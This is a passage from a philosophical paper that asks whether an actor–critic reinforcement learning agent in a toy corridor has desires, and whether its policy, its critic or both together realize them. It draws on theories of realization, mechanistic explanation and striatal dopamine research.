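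The critic therefore changes what an agent learns from a given experience, but an agent trained without one could end up with the same policy. If the critic's role in learning meant that desires were located there, the agent trained with a critic would have had its desires in the critic during training, and the other agent's desires would have had to be somewhere else.

The policy also contributes to the learning role. It determines which actions the agent tries, and learning can't reinforce an action the agent never takes. Because the critic's estimates depend on how the agent behaves, the same step can produce a different error under a different policy.

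Once training ends and the engineers turn learning off, neither the critic nor the policy performs desire's role in learning. Someone who thinks this role is essential to desire could still say the agent has desires if they hold that a capacity for learning is enough, even when the agent can't use it.

### Is the critic's estimate a belief or a desire?

Although the critic is important in learning, its estimates are in many ways more like beliefs than desires, because learning corrects them when they are wrong. A desire can go unsatisfied without being mistaken, so we don't expect people to stop wanting sunshine because it rained.

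An agent that always moves left never reaches the coin, so the correct value of each of the first four squares is 0. A critic that gives those values is as accurate as it could be, even though the agent never gets any reward. Nothing about the critic's estimates pushes the agent to do better, which would be odd if they were desires.

Another of Sripada's talks, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, uses value estimates in much the same way. It describes an agent whose reward function favors cheese over grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which actions lead to which food. But if it acts competently and knowingly, which here means with an accurate value function, it can only choose the actions that lead to cheese. The value function thus serves as the agent's knowledge in this example, while the preference for cheese comes from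 the reward function.

Unlike an ordinary forecast, the critic's estimates help determine which actions the agent will repeat. Suppose someone fixes the corridor critic's estimate for square 1 at 5, so that learning can't change it. Early in training, a step left from square 2 to square 1 produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, which is far more than the coin ever produces. The policy learns to return to square 1 and stay there. Changing the critic's estimate has therefore changed what the agent pursues, even though the coin is still the only source of reward.

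This shows that the critic can redirect the agent, but a false belief can do that too. People who wrongly believe there is gold under the garden will dig there, and they still want gold. The example also depends on someone holding the critic's estimate fixed. If the critic kept learning, staying in square 1 would produce an error of 0.9 × 5 − 5, or −0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate would fall to 4.75. It would keep falling as long as no reward came. If someone wanted to be in square 1 for its own sake, the lack of a coin there would give them no reason to stop wanting it.

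The belief-like reading therefore seems right about the content of the critic's estimates and how they change, while the reply is right about one of their effects. As Pober argued about people, a state with the content of a prediction can still be a desire if the system uses it as one. The critic's estimate is hard to classify because an actor–critic agent corrects it like a belief while also letting it shape the policy's tendencies, as a desire would.

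*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests that this combination may be normal. The paper observes that in standard reinforcement learning, reward is both the teaching signal that updates the agent's estimates and the target that the agent is supposed to maximize. In the corridor, the reward of 1 for reaching the coin serves as both. De Font-Reaulx argues that in natural agents the teaching signal and the target are different.

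The argument considers two accounts of reward in people and finds a problem with each. On the first, reward consists of innate signals set off by things such as food, sex and injury. These could serve as teaching signals because they are simple and we don't have to learn them. But if they were also the target, love and science would be merely ways of setting them off, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that did so directly. On the second account, reward consists of achieving goals we have acquired, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. These goals are more plausible targets, but we presumably learned them, and that learning would already have needed a target of its own.

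De Font-Reaulx's solution is that reward signals are evidence of something else, which the mind represents and tries to obtain, and which the talk calls "basic value". Similarly, light on the retina helps us judge how far away an object is, but our judgment is about the object, not the retina. On this view, we can also revise our estimates of basic value by thinking. Someone who wants a donut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, without tasting it. This works even if nothing in the world corresponds to basic value. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and whose behavior we could fully explain even if there were no such property.

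If this is correct, learning-based theories are wrong to infer what an agent wants directly from what reinforces its behavior. A signal can even be systematically misleading. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar, so ordinary temporal-difference learning never arrives at the right estimates. On this account, value representations can be accurate or inaccurate, like beliefs, and they steer behavior, like desires.

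De Font-Reaulx's account of basic value fits some artificial agents better than others. It defines basic value partly as something that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Estimates of future reward play a similar role when a DQN chooses an action or AlphaGo chooses a move, but they don't regulate the choices of a trained actor–critic agent.

Haas defends a theory that supports counting value estimates as desires still more directly. On Haas's valuational theory, an organism desires something if it attributes either a subjective reward or an expected value to that thing. The attribution is "subpersonal", meaning that a process in the organism makes it without the organism having to think. Haas presents this as an alternative to Schroeder's reward theory, which covers only the things we want for their own sake. By adding expected value, Haas can also explain why we want things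 as a means to something else, such as grinding beans to make coffee.

In the corridor, the agent could want the coin for its own sake because the coin gives reward, even though square 5 has a value of 0. The agent wants square 4 as a means because of that square's expected value. But Haas's theory is about organisms, which are supposed to assign rewards themselves. The corridor agent's reward comes from outside, so the critic alone accounts only for the desire for square 4 as a means.

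The theory also leaves out the policy when we apply it to a trained actor–critic agent. If we delete the critic and no reward is attributed to anything, the theory implies that the agent wants nothing, although it still walks to the coin every time. Haas suggests that we may eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value. Those notions would work well enough for a DQN, but they would leave us without a term for the tendencies that move an actor–critic agent.

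An agent's values may also involve more than rewards and estimates. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2025) argues that identifying values with either is incomplete for people and other animals, because reward can also lie in how the agent divides up the possibilities it considers. For example, an agent that represented a square with a coin and an empty square as the same state could not assign them different values, however well its critic learned.

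## Can several components realize one desire together?

Lewis's definition allows a desire to be a joint state of the policy and the critic, but it gives no rule for when two components make up one realizer. Philosophers have met the same problem with pain, and they distinguish the part of the nervous system that stands out as responsible for a pain from the larger state that is enough for someone to be in pain.

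### Core and total realizers

The standard example of a realizer for pain is the firing of C-fibers, thin nerve fibers that carry signals from injured tissue. In 1981 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that this firing is at best a partial realizer. C-fibers in a laboratory dish could fire without anyone being in pain, because their firing causes wincing and distress only when the rest of the nervous system is working too.

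Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, distinguishes two ways that states of a system can realize a property, such as being in pain. The core realizer is a state of the part of the system "most readily identifiable as playing a crucial causal role" in producing or sustaining the property. The total realizer is a state of the system that contains the core realizer and suffices for the property. For pain, the system runs from receptors in the skin through the spinal cord to parts of the brainstem, thalamus and cortex.

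Wilson illustrates the definitions with a blood pressure of 120/80. The condition of the heart and arteries stands out as its cause, so the core realizer might be a strong heart together with clogged arteries. But the same heart and arteries could produce a different pressure if the rest of the circulation were different, so the total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system. It doesn't include the person's height or hair color, which have nothing to do with circulation, or the oxygen in the air, which is a background condition the system needs in order to work at all.

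Wilson uses the distinction to attack two assumptions that philosophers of mind often make together. The sufficiency thesis is that a realizer is enough by itself for whatever it realizes. The constitutivity thesis is that a realizer consists entirely of physical states inside the individual. A core realizer is not sufficient, and Wilson argues that for some properties nothing meets both conditions. Two physically identical animals can differ in evolutionary fitness because they live in different places, so only the animal and its surroundings together suffice for its fitness. Wilson thinks many beliefs and desires depend on the individual's surroundings in the same way.

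The corridor agent may be an example. If we put the trained agent in a mirror-image corridor with the coin on the left, its policy and critic are unchanged, but it walks away from the coin. Nothing inside the agent makes its state a desire for the coin rather than for the right-hand end. If the state is a desire for the coin, that is partly because of where the agent is or how it was trained. We can still ask which of the agent's components contribute to the desire.

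### What counts as the core in the corridor

Suppose the trained agent wants the coin and is still learning. The core realizer could be the numbers stored in the policy or the estimates stored in the critic. It could also be both together, since the core realizer of blood pressure includes both the heart and the arteries. If desire has a motivational role and a learning role, the total realizer would include the policy, the critic, the error that links them, the rules for updating each, and the input that carries the number of the agent's square. The computer's power supply would be a background condition, like oxygen.

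According to Wilson, which part stands out as the core depends on what we already know and what we want to explain. If we want to know why the agent just moved right from square 3, we can cite its policy, which gives that move a probability close to 1, without mentioning the critic. But we might want to know why this agent reaches the coin in 4 moves while another, trained on the same rewards without a critic, takes about 13. Both agents act on their policies, so we explain the difference by citing the critic. If someone moves the coin and the agent eventually learns to follow it, an explanation has to mention both the policy and the critic.

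For total realizers, Wilson resists the conclusion that the dispute between the policy and the critic is a matter of taste. Whether a given state of the whole system suffices for a desire does not depend on our interests, even though what we find most striking does.

Explaining how a desire came about is also different from explaining what realizes it. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich contrast etiological explanations, which trace a thing's earlier causes (such as a worm's evolution), with constitutive ones, which describe the parts at work in it (such as the worm's physiology). The critic is prominent in the explanation of how the agent acquired its habit, but that explanation is etiological, so the critic's role in it doesn't make the critic a realizer of the desire the agent has now.

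Wilson's definition also allows the core of a desire to be a part that helps to sustain the habit, which strengthens the case for the critic. While learning is on, the critic does help to sustain it, since lowering its estimate for square 4 to 0 makes the agent less likely to go there. Once learning is off, the same change has no effect, so there is little reason to call the critic the core of the agent's present desire.

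### One desire, several or none

It is a weak claim that the critic belongs to the total realizer. Every core belongs to something larger, so someone who locates the desire in the policy can accept this, just as someone who identifies pain with C-fiber firing can accept that the rest of the nervous system matters. Four claims are easy to confuse here:

| Claim | What it means for the corridor agent |
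|---|---|
| One desire with a small core | One component, such as the policy, is the core, and the others complete the total realizer |
| One desire with no core | The policy and critic fill the role together, and neither stands out |
| Several desires | A state of the policy is one desire for the coin, and a state of the critic is another |
| No desire | Neither component does enough to have the role of a desire, and nor do the two together |

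The four correspond roughly to the ways of describing the club whose members share the treasurer's work.

A desire with no core is compatible with Wilson's view. Wilson's definition of a total realizer mentions a core, but Wilson notes that one could drop the mention without changing the view much, since the main requirement is that some state of the system suffices for the desire. Distributed realization in the strict sense requires more than a large total realizer, because no component can fill the desire's role alone. A desire with no core would meet this condition, and so would a desire whose core is made up of the policy and critic together.

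The agent has several desires only if each component can realize one by itself. It would then have two desires for the coin, which seems odd when the critic and policy agree, but less odd when they disagree. Suppose someone rewrites the critic so that it ranks square 1 highest, while the policy still moves the agent right. If each component realizes a desire, the agent now has two conflicting desires. If the components realize one desire together, that desire has been damaged, or perhaps no longer exists.

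Even in this case, the desires would belong to the agent and not to its components. Wilson makes a similar point about vision. A surgeon can damage part of the visual system, but it is the person who sees or fails to see. Likewise, if a desire were realized in the critic, the agent would have that desire, not the critic.

The choice among the four claims depends mostly on how much of desire's role a state must fill to count as a desire. If it only has to move the agent to act, the policy alone qualifies. If it must also evaluate outcomes and guide learning, the policy alone doesn't qualify, and the serious options are that several components realize one desire together or that the agent has no desire.

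### Holistic theories of desire

The view that a desire can be spread across several components finds natural support in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holistic theories, on which no single feature of desire is essential. On these theories, to desire something is to have enough of a set of features that includes the familiar effects on action, pleasure and attention, along with a belief that the thing is good. The set can also include commonplaces about desire, such as that creatures tend to desire what they need to survive.

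The corridor agent's policy has something like desire's effect on action. The critic estimates how promising each square is, so it has something like a belief that a state is good. It may also have something like pleasure, though this is more doubtful. Neither component has anything like attention. Together they have more of the features associated with desire than either has alone, but it is unclear whether they have enough to realize a desire.

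These theories also make sense of a desire's strength when its effects don't match. If no single effect defines that strength, a parent may do less for a child when sleepy than when wide awake without wanting the child's welfare any less. A holistic theorist could likewise treat the corridor agent's mismatched figures after its first success, 0.62 in the policy and 0.5 in the critic, as imperfect signs of one desire. But we have independent reason to think that one desire lies behind the parent's varying behavior, while the agent's two figures are simply stored in different places.

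A holistic definition also allows a single component to realize a desire. On the functionalist version, a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the roles on the list, and one component might do that. A deep Q-network, for example, uses its action values both to select actions and to determine its errors. Holism removes the reason for insisting that a desire must be in one component, but whether a particular agent's desire is spread out depends on how the agent is built.

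On the interpretationist version, a desire needs no inner realizer, because it is a state of the whole agent that shows in its behavior. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) illustrates this approach by attributing desires, such as a desire to start cooking, to agents in a cooking task, including agents trained with the actor–critic algorithm PPO. For each desire, it measures how often an agent is in a position to fulfill it and how likely the agent is to do so. In one environment, a PPO agent never fulfilled the desire to serve food, although it often fulfilled the others. These measurements use only what the agent does, so they would be the same whichever part of the network produced the behavior.

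Friedman and Duede (2026) defend a related view about language models in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that matching structures inside a model to beliefs and desires is too fragile a method, and that interpretation should start from behavior.

The critic can still matter to an interpretationist because it affects behavior over time. Suppose two copies of the trained corridor agent start in square 3, with the coin moved to square 1, and only one copy can still learn. At first, both walk right. The copy that can't learn will keep doing so indefinitely. The other will eventually find the coin through occasional moves to the left, though this may take a long time, and its prediction errors will then train it to go left. Someone who watched only the first episodes would have no reason to attribute different desires to the two, but after watching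 for longer they could reasonably say that the learning copy wants the coin and the other merely wants to be at the right-hand end.

### Does distribution make desire too cheap?

If several parts can realize a desire together, almost anything may seem to have desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of functionalism generally charge it with finding mental states in too many things. Block calls this fault "liberalism" in *Troubles with Functionalism*. Allowing a desire to be spread across parts seems to make the problem worse, because we can add parts until all the jobs on the list are done. When a thermostat sits next to a computer that forecasts the temperature, the thermostat acts and the computer predicts, but nobody would conclude that the pair wants a warm house.

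One reply is that parts realize a desire together only if they work together. The thermostat and the computer next to it do not, since the thermostat would behave the same if someone took the computer away. In an actor–critic agent that is still learning, the critic's estimates alter the policy through the error, and the policy's choices determine which squares the critic learns about. The reply succeeds, but it also implies that the critic is not part of a fully trained agent's desire, because removing the critic once learning is off would not change the agent's behavior.

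*Realization* (Wilson 2004) discusses stricter conditions proposed by Jack Lyons. A part of the mind counts as a system for some task only if it is isolable (it doesn't depend on the results of other cognitive functions), specialized (it performs no other cognitive function), and unitary (nothing less than the whole of it performs the task). The policy and critic together would probably fail these conditions. If the task is learning to reach the coin, for instance, they aren't specialized, because the policy also chooses the moves.

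But Wilson doubts that the conditions suit systems in general. The circulatory system isn't specialized either, since it delivers nutrients, removes waste and helps the body fight infection, and it isn't clear that it does any of these independently of other systems. The requirement of unity is more useful here because it rules out adding idle parts to a complete realizer, which was the worry about the thermostat, but still allows a realizer to have several parts.

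Interpretationists need a different reply because they don't look at an agent's parts. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure form of interpretationism, on which something has beliefs and desires if we can interpret it as having them, from a supplemented form, which adds further conditions. The pure form may imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Daniel Dennett avoids this by requiring that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The corridor agent may well fail Dennett's test, since its policy amounts to four probabilities and "it moves right" predicts everything the trained agent does. An agent that found coins in thousands of different mazes would have a better chance of passing.

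Simple agents that meet the interpretationist's definition of desire may still seem too simple to want anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, accept that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and stress that on this view attitudes don't require consciousness or intelligence. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, is more cautious and says that language models have "quasi-desires". As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers keeps the interpretationist's definition but uses it only to define the new term, which leaves open whether quasi-desires are desires. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if Dennett is right, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

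The objection also fails to account for how little some rival theories require. On the simplest action-based theory, a disposition to move right would be enough for a desire, so the policy would have one on its own. Requiring several components to realize a desire together is a stricter standard, and fewer agents will meet it.

### Drawing the boundary

If the realizer can include the critic as well as the policy, it is not obvious why it should exclude other things that affect what the agent does, such as the learning rates, the computer and the engineer who switched it on. Wilson answers that a total realizer is a state of a system, and that we discover the limits of systems rather than choose them. Physiologists, for example, discovered what the digestive system consists of. Wilson thinks two candidates for the relevant system should rarely be equally good, because real biological systems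 are so complex.

We also can't make the realizer as small as we like by calling everything else a background condition. Wilson points out that, given enough background conditions, the firing of a single neuron could realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green. By the same reasoning, a single number in the corridor agent's policy could realize its desire for the coin. But the neuron and the number each contribute almost nothing to the states they supposedly realize.

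This is persuasive for the circulation of the blood, but less so for desire. Wilson concedes in a note that what we should say about pain depends on our theory of pain, because the theory specifies which system is relevant. Philosophers agree fairly well about what circulation is, but not about what desire is, and a theory of desire based on action picks out a smaller system than one based on learning. In trained networks, the components may also overlap. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes a world model, and *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) finds an implicit one in a critic.

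Once we have settled which activity we are asking about, experiments can help show which parts contribute to it. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Under this test, a part belongs to the mechanism for a whole's activity if some change to the part's activity changes the whole's activity, and some change to the whole's activity changes the part's. To test whether a neuron belongs to the mechanism that makes a worm move backwards when tapped on the head, a researcher can disable the neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, and can tap the worm and see whether the neuron fires.

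The two changes must be between the part and the whole, not between two parts. During training, the critic and the policy affect each other, but this alone doesn't show that they belong to one mechanism. Two rival shops may adjust their prices in response to each other without being parts of one business.

Critics objected that we can't change what a whole does and then observe the effect on its parts, because the whole's activity consists of what the parts do. Craver and colleagues therefore revised the test in 2021. They treat the activity as a process with a beginning, such as the tap, and an end, such as the worm's retreat. In three experiments, researchers disable the part while starting the process, activate the part directly, and start the process normally while recording from the part. The part's activity must also be of the same kind and within roughly the same range in all three.

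### Testing the policy and the critic

The corridor agent does two things worth testing. It learns to walk from square 1 to the coin during training, and it makes that walk afterward with learning turned off.

| Activity and part | Disable the part | Activate the part | Run the process and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the coin: policy | With even odds for each move, the agent takes 20 moves on average instead of 4 | Fixing its output at "right" takes the agent to the coin | It favors "right" in each square |
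| Walking to the coin: critic | No effect | No effect | Its estimate rises from 0.729 to 1 along the way |
| Learning to reach the coin: policy | With its odds held even, the agent never improves | Giving it a strong preference for "right" sends the agent straight to the coin | Its probabilities shift towards "right" |
| Learning to reach the coin: critic | With its estimates held at 0, the agent learns only the last move | With its final estimates supplied at the start, the agent learns to go right before it has found the coin | Its estimates rise |

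Activating the critic during training teaches the agent to go right even though it hasn't yet had any reward. With the final estimates in place, a step to the right gives an error of zero and any step to the left gives a negative error, which discourages the agent from going left.

The critic and the policy both pass the test for learning to reach the coin, and the policy also passes for walking to it. For walking, the critic passes in only one direction, because its estimates change as the agent walks but changing them doesn't affect the walk. Craver's original test leaves such cases undecided. However, Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver draws a firmer conclusion in a similar case. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform a mental task, but preventing the change doesn't stop them from performing it,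 so Craver excludes blood flow from the mechanism. The same reasoning would exclude the critic from the mechanism for walking to the coin. If the engineers delete the critic, the test can no longer be applied to it.

A part can contribute even if removing it seems to make no difference. People's two kidneys both work, for example, but if one is removed, the other takes over. For this reason, Craver and colleagues don't treat failure in their test as proof that a part is irrelevant. The corridor's critic can't take over from the policy in this way, because it can't choose moves without a world model. In an agent with a world model, the critic might be a real backup, and we would learn less from deleting it after training.

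The requirement that the part's activity stay within the same range also matters. Fixing the critic's estimate for square 1 at 5 made the agent stay there, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed that the critic controls what the agent pursues. With a single coin worth 1, an accurate estimate in this corridor is never above 1. Craver and colleagues give the example of a worm's neuron that dies if a researcher stimulates it hard enough, which doesn't show that the neuron's death has any part in the worm's ordinary response to touch. The experiment with the final estimates is better evidence, because ordinary training produces those numbers.

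Baumgartner and Casini think that the revised test has deeper faults. They construct a case in which a part passes every experiment but never carries any influence from the beginning of the process to the end, because it responds to the beginning only in some circumstances and affects the end only in others. The same could easily happen with a critic. A researcher might record its estimates rising as a trained agent walks to the coin, and then find that changing the estimates of an agent still in training changes where it goes. Both results would be real, but together they wouldn't show that the critic helps the trained agent walk to the coin. All the experiments have to be done on the agent at the same stage, with learning either always on or always off.

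The revised test also has trouble with parts that the process needs but doesn't change. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle on which the pedals turn. The bicycle won't work without it, but pedaling doesn't alter it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini reply that it is then hard to exclude gravity, which is also needed and unchanged. The agent's learning rates are like the bracket, since setting them to zero stops all learning but training leaves them unchanged. The obvious way to include the learning rates and exclude the power supply is to say that only the learning rates are parts of the agent, but the revised test no longer requires a component to be part of the whole.

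*Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revision makes the relation between a mechanism and its parts an ordinary causal one, in which a part is just something that passes an influence along. If so, passing the test can't show whether the critic is part of a desire or one of its causes. The experiments still show that a boundary drawn around the agent's learning must include the critic, while one drawn around the trained agent's walking need not.

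### Causes without a single location

A remaining worry is that a state spread over several components can't cause anything. A policy can move the agent and a critic can produce an estimate, but "the policy and critic together" may seem to be only a name for two separate causes.

Something spread across several parts can still be a cause. Endicott, in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, discusses the hardness of a diamond, which no single carbon atom has. The diamond is hard because its atoms bond in a lattice, a property of the whole diamond that is explained by the atoms and their bonds. Similarly, the properties of a computer's circuits together give the computer a structure that no single circuit has. On Endicott's account, such a structure can fill a functional role even though it takes several parts to produce it. A joint state of the policy and critic could fill the role of a desire in the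 same way.

A more careful version of the worry is that the joint state adds no causal power. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim holds that a mental state has no causal powers beyond those of the physical state that realizes it. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, present this principle as part of Kim's case against treating mental causes as separate from physical ones. In a trained agent with learning off, the policy alone moves the agent, so including the critic in the realizer adds no power to do so. Someone who thinks the desire is spread across components needs to find something they do only in combination.

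If the coin disappears while the agent is still learning, the agent gradually stops heading for it. This requires the critic to supply an expectation, the error to compare it with the result, and the policy to change. Without a critic, arriving in an empty square 5 would give an error of zero, and the agent would keep going there. Giving up on the missing coin therefore seems a reasonable example of one state with a power that neither the critic nor the policy has by itself. It is also something we expect of a creature with desires.

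But the components do their parts of this job at different times. The policy acts first, and the error changes it afterward. This may be no more of a problem than the components being spread out in space, since the heart also contributes to circulation by doing different things at different times. The policy and critic both exist throughout, and they remain disposed to interact.

It is harder to say whether a deleted critic could still be part of what realizes a desire the agent has now. Wilson and Craver don't rule this out. Some things are what they are partly because of their history. For example, a perfect copy of a dollar bill is not a dollar bill if a forger made it. Some philosophers think biological functions also depend on history, so that the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for pumping. The encyclopedia's article on desire describes theories that apply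 this idea to desires, defining them as states whose function is to produce certain actions. On such a theory, the policy's disposition to move right might be a desire for the coin because getting the coin, which the critic helped register, trained that disposition.

This would help explain how the agent in the mirror-image corridor could still want the coin while walking away from it. But it makes the critic part of what makes the state a desire for the coin, without giving the critic any influence over what the agent does next. As Wilson and Craver note, many different histories could produce the same causal powers. If an engineer entered the same parameters into a new agent's policy by hand, that agent would walk down the corridor in exactly the same way.

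## Does the brain divide motivation between an actor and a critic?

People have desires if anything does. If one part of the human brain evaluates prospects and another selects actions, an agent can have desires even when different components do these jobs. Neuroscientists have been developing this idea since the 1990s. In its best-known form, the lower part of a structure called the striatum is the critic, the upper part is the actor, and dopamine carries the temporal-difference error to both.

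The striatum, deep in the brain, is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, which help select and learn actions. Its lower (ventral) part includes the nucleus accumbens, and its upper (dorsal) part consists of most of the caudate nucleus and the putamen. Both parts receive dopamine from the midbrain, though largely from different groups of cells.

### How the proposal developed

The proposal began with a resemblance between dopamine activity and the error. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys learning to associate a stimulus with a reward. At first, the cells fired when the reward arrived. As the monkeys learned, the cells began to fire at the stimulus instead, and if the reward did not appear, the cells' firing dropped at the moment the reward was due. The corridor agent's errors similarly move back from the coin to the earlier squares.

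Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, suggested that dopamine cells might serve both functions of the error, correcting the critic's predictions and reinforcing the actor's choices. One signal could do both because the two learning rules are almost the same, except that the actor's rule applies only to the action just selected. Barto also placed beside the learning critic a fixed one, which scores sensations, such as the taste of food, in a way that evolution has wired in. An animal's reward signal therefore comes from inside the animal, unlike the corridor agent's.

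A companion chapter by Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that the critic is located in the striosomes, small patches of tissue scattered through the striatum, and in some of the cells they connect to. In their scheme, the actor includes the matrix, the tissue that surrounds the patches.

*Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia* (Joel, Niv and Ruppin, 2002) found that this arrangement did not fit the known anatomy. The critic's estimates help determine the error, so the critic must be able to influence the dopamine cells that broadcast it. In rats, the striosomes of the dorsal striatum have reciprocal connections with only a small group of those cells, and there was no evidence of such connections in primates.

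The timing was also wrong. The error adds the new estimate and subtracts the old one, so a promising stimulus should first excite the dopamine cells and later inhibit them. Signals from the striatum probably arrive in the opposite order, because the inhibitory route is direct and the excitatory route passes through at least two more connections. The cells would then go quiet at a promising stimulus, the reverse of what Schultz saw.

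The ventral striatum seemed a better candidate. It sends signals to most of the dopamine system, and many of its cells respond to rewards and to stimuli that predict them. But Joel and colleagues concluded only that it might be part of the mechanism, and suggested that part of the prefrontal cortex might supply the predictions. Later papers cite their review for the firmer claim that the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor.

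### Choosing juice in a brain scanner

O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004), in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, tested the proposal in people using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In the main task, participants chose between two abstract pictures. One brought fruit juice 60 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. On neutral trials, a different pair brought a tasteless liquid with the same odds.

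In the control task, a computer chose a picture and the participants only indicated which one it had chosen. They could still learn which pictures predicted juice, but they had no choices to improve. A critic would be useful in both tasks, but an actor only in the one where participants chose for themselves. The critic's region should therefore track the prediction error in both tasks, while the actor's region should track it more strongly when participants choose.

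The results matched these predictions. When juice was at stake, participants chose the better picture 1.92 times as often as the worse one. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the error in both tasks. Activity in the anterior caudate, which is part of the dorsal striatum, correlated with it when participants chose but not detectably when the computer did. An effect can be significant in only one task even if it hardly differs between the two, but a direct comparison confirmed that the caudate responded more strongly to errors when people chose.

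The evidence that people learned the control task was weaker. They came to respond faster on juice trials than on neutral ones, but the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.054). Inattention might therefore explain some of the difference in the caudate, but not why the ventral striatum still tracked the error.

The experiment shows where prediction errors appear, not where the brain stores its estimates or its policy. The caudate result also fits awkwardly with later versions of the proposal. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008), in *Silencing the critics*, limit the actor to the dorsolateral striatum, the rat's counterpart of the putamen. They assign the rat's counterpart of the caudate to goal-directed choice, which they think an actor–critic system can't support. Yet they cite the juice experiment as evidence for their division between actor and critic.

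### Rats with a damaged critic

Takahashi and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment on rats that had received cocaine one to three months earlier. In each problem, the rats smelled one of two new odors. Responding to one odor brought sugar water, and responding to the other brought bitter quinine, so the rats had to learn which odor to respond to. The experimenters then swapped the outcomes of the two odors.

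In rats given only saline, cells in the ventral striatum began to distinguish the odors before the rats responded accurately. Cells in the dorsolateral striatum did so only as accuracy improved. We would expect this order if a critic learns first and then teaches an actor. But the ventral cells fired more for the odor paired with quinine, which a critic should value less. Perhaps these cells signal how much an outcome matters, or represent value with the sign reversed.

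In the cocaine-treated rats, the ventral cells as a group did not distinguish the odors at any stage, and slightly more dorsolateral cells than usual responded to the odors. These rats still learned the problems but managed fewer of the swaps.

On one explanation, the damaged critic gives every situation the same value. If we ignore discounting, the two value terms in the error then cancel and only the reward remains. The same is true of the corridor agent without a critic, which learns only the last move. But the odor task has only one move, so the rats could learn it without a critic. A working critic's prediction rises to match the reward, which reduces the error to zero and stops the habit from growing. Without a critic, every success strengthens the habit further, so the rats' habit might have become too strong to reverse easily when the odors swapped.

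The other explanation is that cocaine disrupts the dopamine signal itself. In that case, neither the critic nor the actor could learn from the signal, and some other system must have taught the rats the task. Takahashi and colleagues propose recording from dopamine cells to test the two explanations. They also expect a task that needs a series of actions to reveal much greater damage.

In cocaine-treated rats, cells in the basolateral amygdala keep signaling the odors' old meanings after a swap. Removing this region restores normal performance, so the ventral striatum may not be the immediate source of the rats' difficulty with swaps.

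### Hunger, salt and motivational state

People who have just eaten usually want food less, and they don't have to learn this. Barto assumed a fixed motivational state for simplicity, which left such changes out of the model. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Dayan argued that the standard model needed more than a small adjustment to account for them.

One of Dayan's examples is an experiment by Berridge and Schulkin. They gave rats sugar water and salt water, one flavored bitter and the other sour. They then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives and offered them the two flavors in plain water. The rats preferred the flavor that had accompanied the salt. An actor–critic agent could register a lack of salt as part of its state, but it would have to learn how to respond, and these rats had no chance to learn.

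In another experiment, hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to obtain food pellets. The experimenters then let half of them eat their fill of ordinary food and tested all of them without pellets. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry ones but the second much less often. Other rats, which had eaten some of the pellets while full before the test, were reluctant to perform the first action as well as the second.

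Hunger seems to have directly affected the action nearest to the food. It affected the earlier action only after the rats had discovered what the pellets were worth to them on a full stomach. Following Dickinson and Balleine, Dayan attributes the two effects to different motivational systems. The Pavlovian system responds to stimuli associated with a reward and is immediately sensitive to bodily needs. The instrumental system chooses actions for their outcomes, but it relies on what the animal has learned about the value of those outcomes.

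The Pavlovian system can also energize actions unrelated to the reward it anticipates. A rat working for one food works faster when it encounters a signal for another, unless the shell (the outer part) of its nucleus accumbens is damaged. The standard model does not explain how vigorously an agent acts. In Dayan's revised model, the prediction error controls both learning and the vigor of habits, and a hard-wired evaluator makes the error sensitive to bodily needs. If this model is right, the brain's critic contributes to present action, unlike the critic in a trained actor–critic agent.

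Two human cases also suggest that the ventral striatum does more than drive learning. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) quotes a report on patients with electrodes in this region. Within a minute of the current being turned on, one patient remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. Another said she would like to take up bowling again, a favorite pastime 12 years earlier. These are only anecdotes, but learning can hardly explain such sudden plans. If the ventral striatum is a critic, it also seems able to prompt new aims.

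### Does the dorsal striatum store values?

A rival proposal has no separate actor. Dayan describes a version of the dopamine theory in which the brain chooses actions by their learned values, much as a deep Q-network does. The dorsal striatum would then hold estimates of reward instead of a policy.

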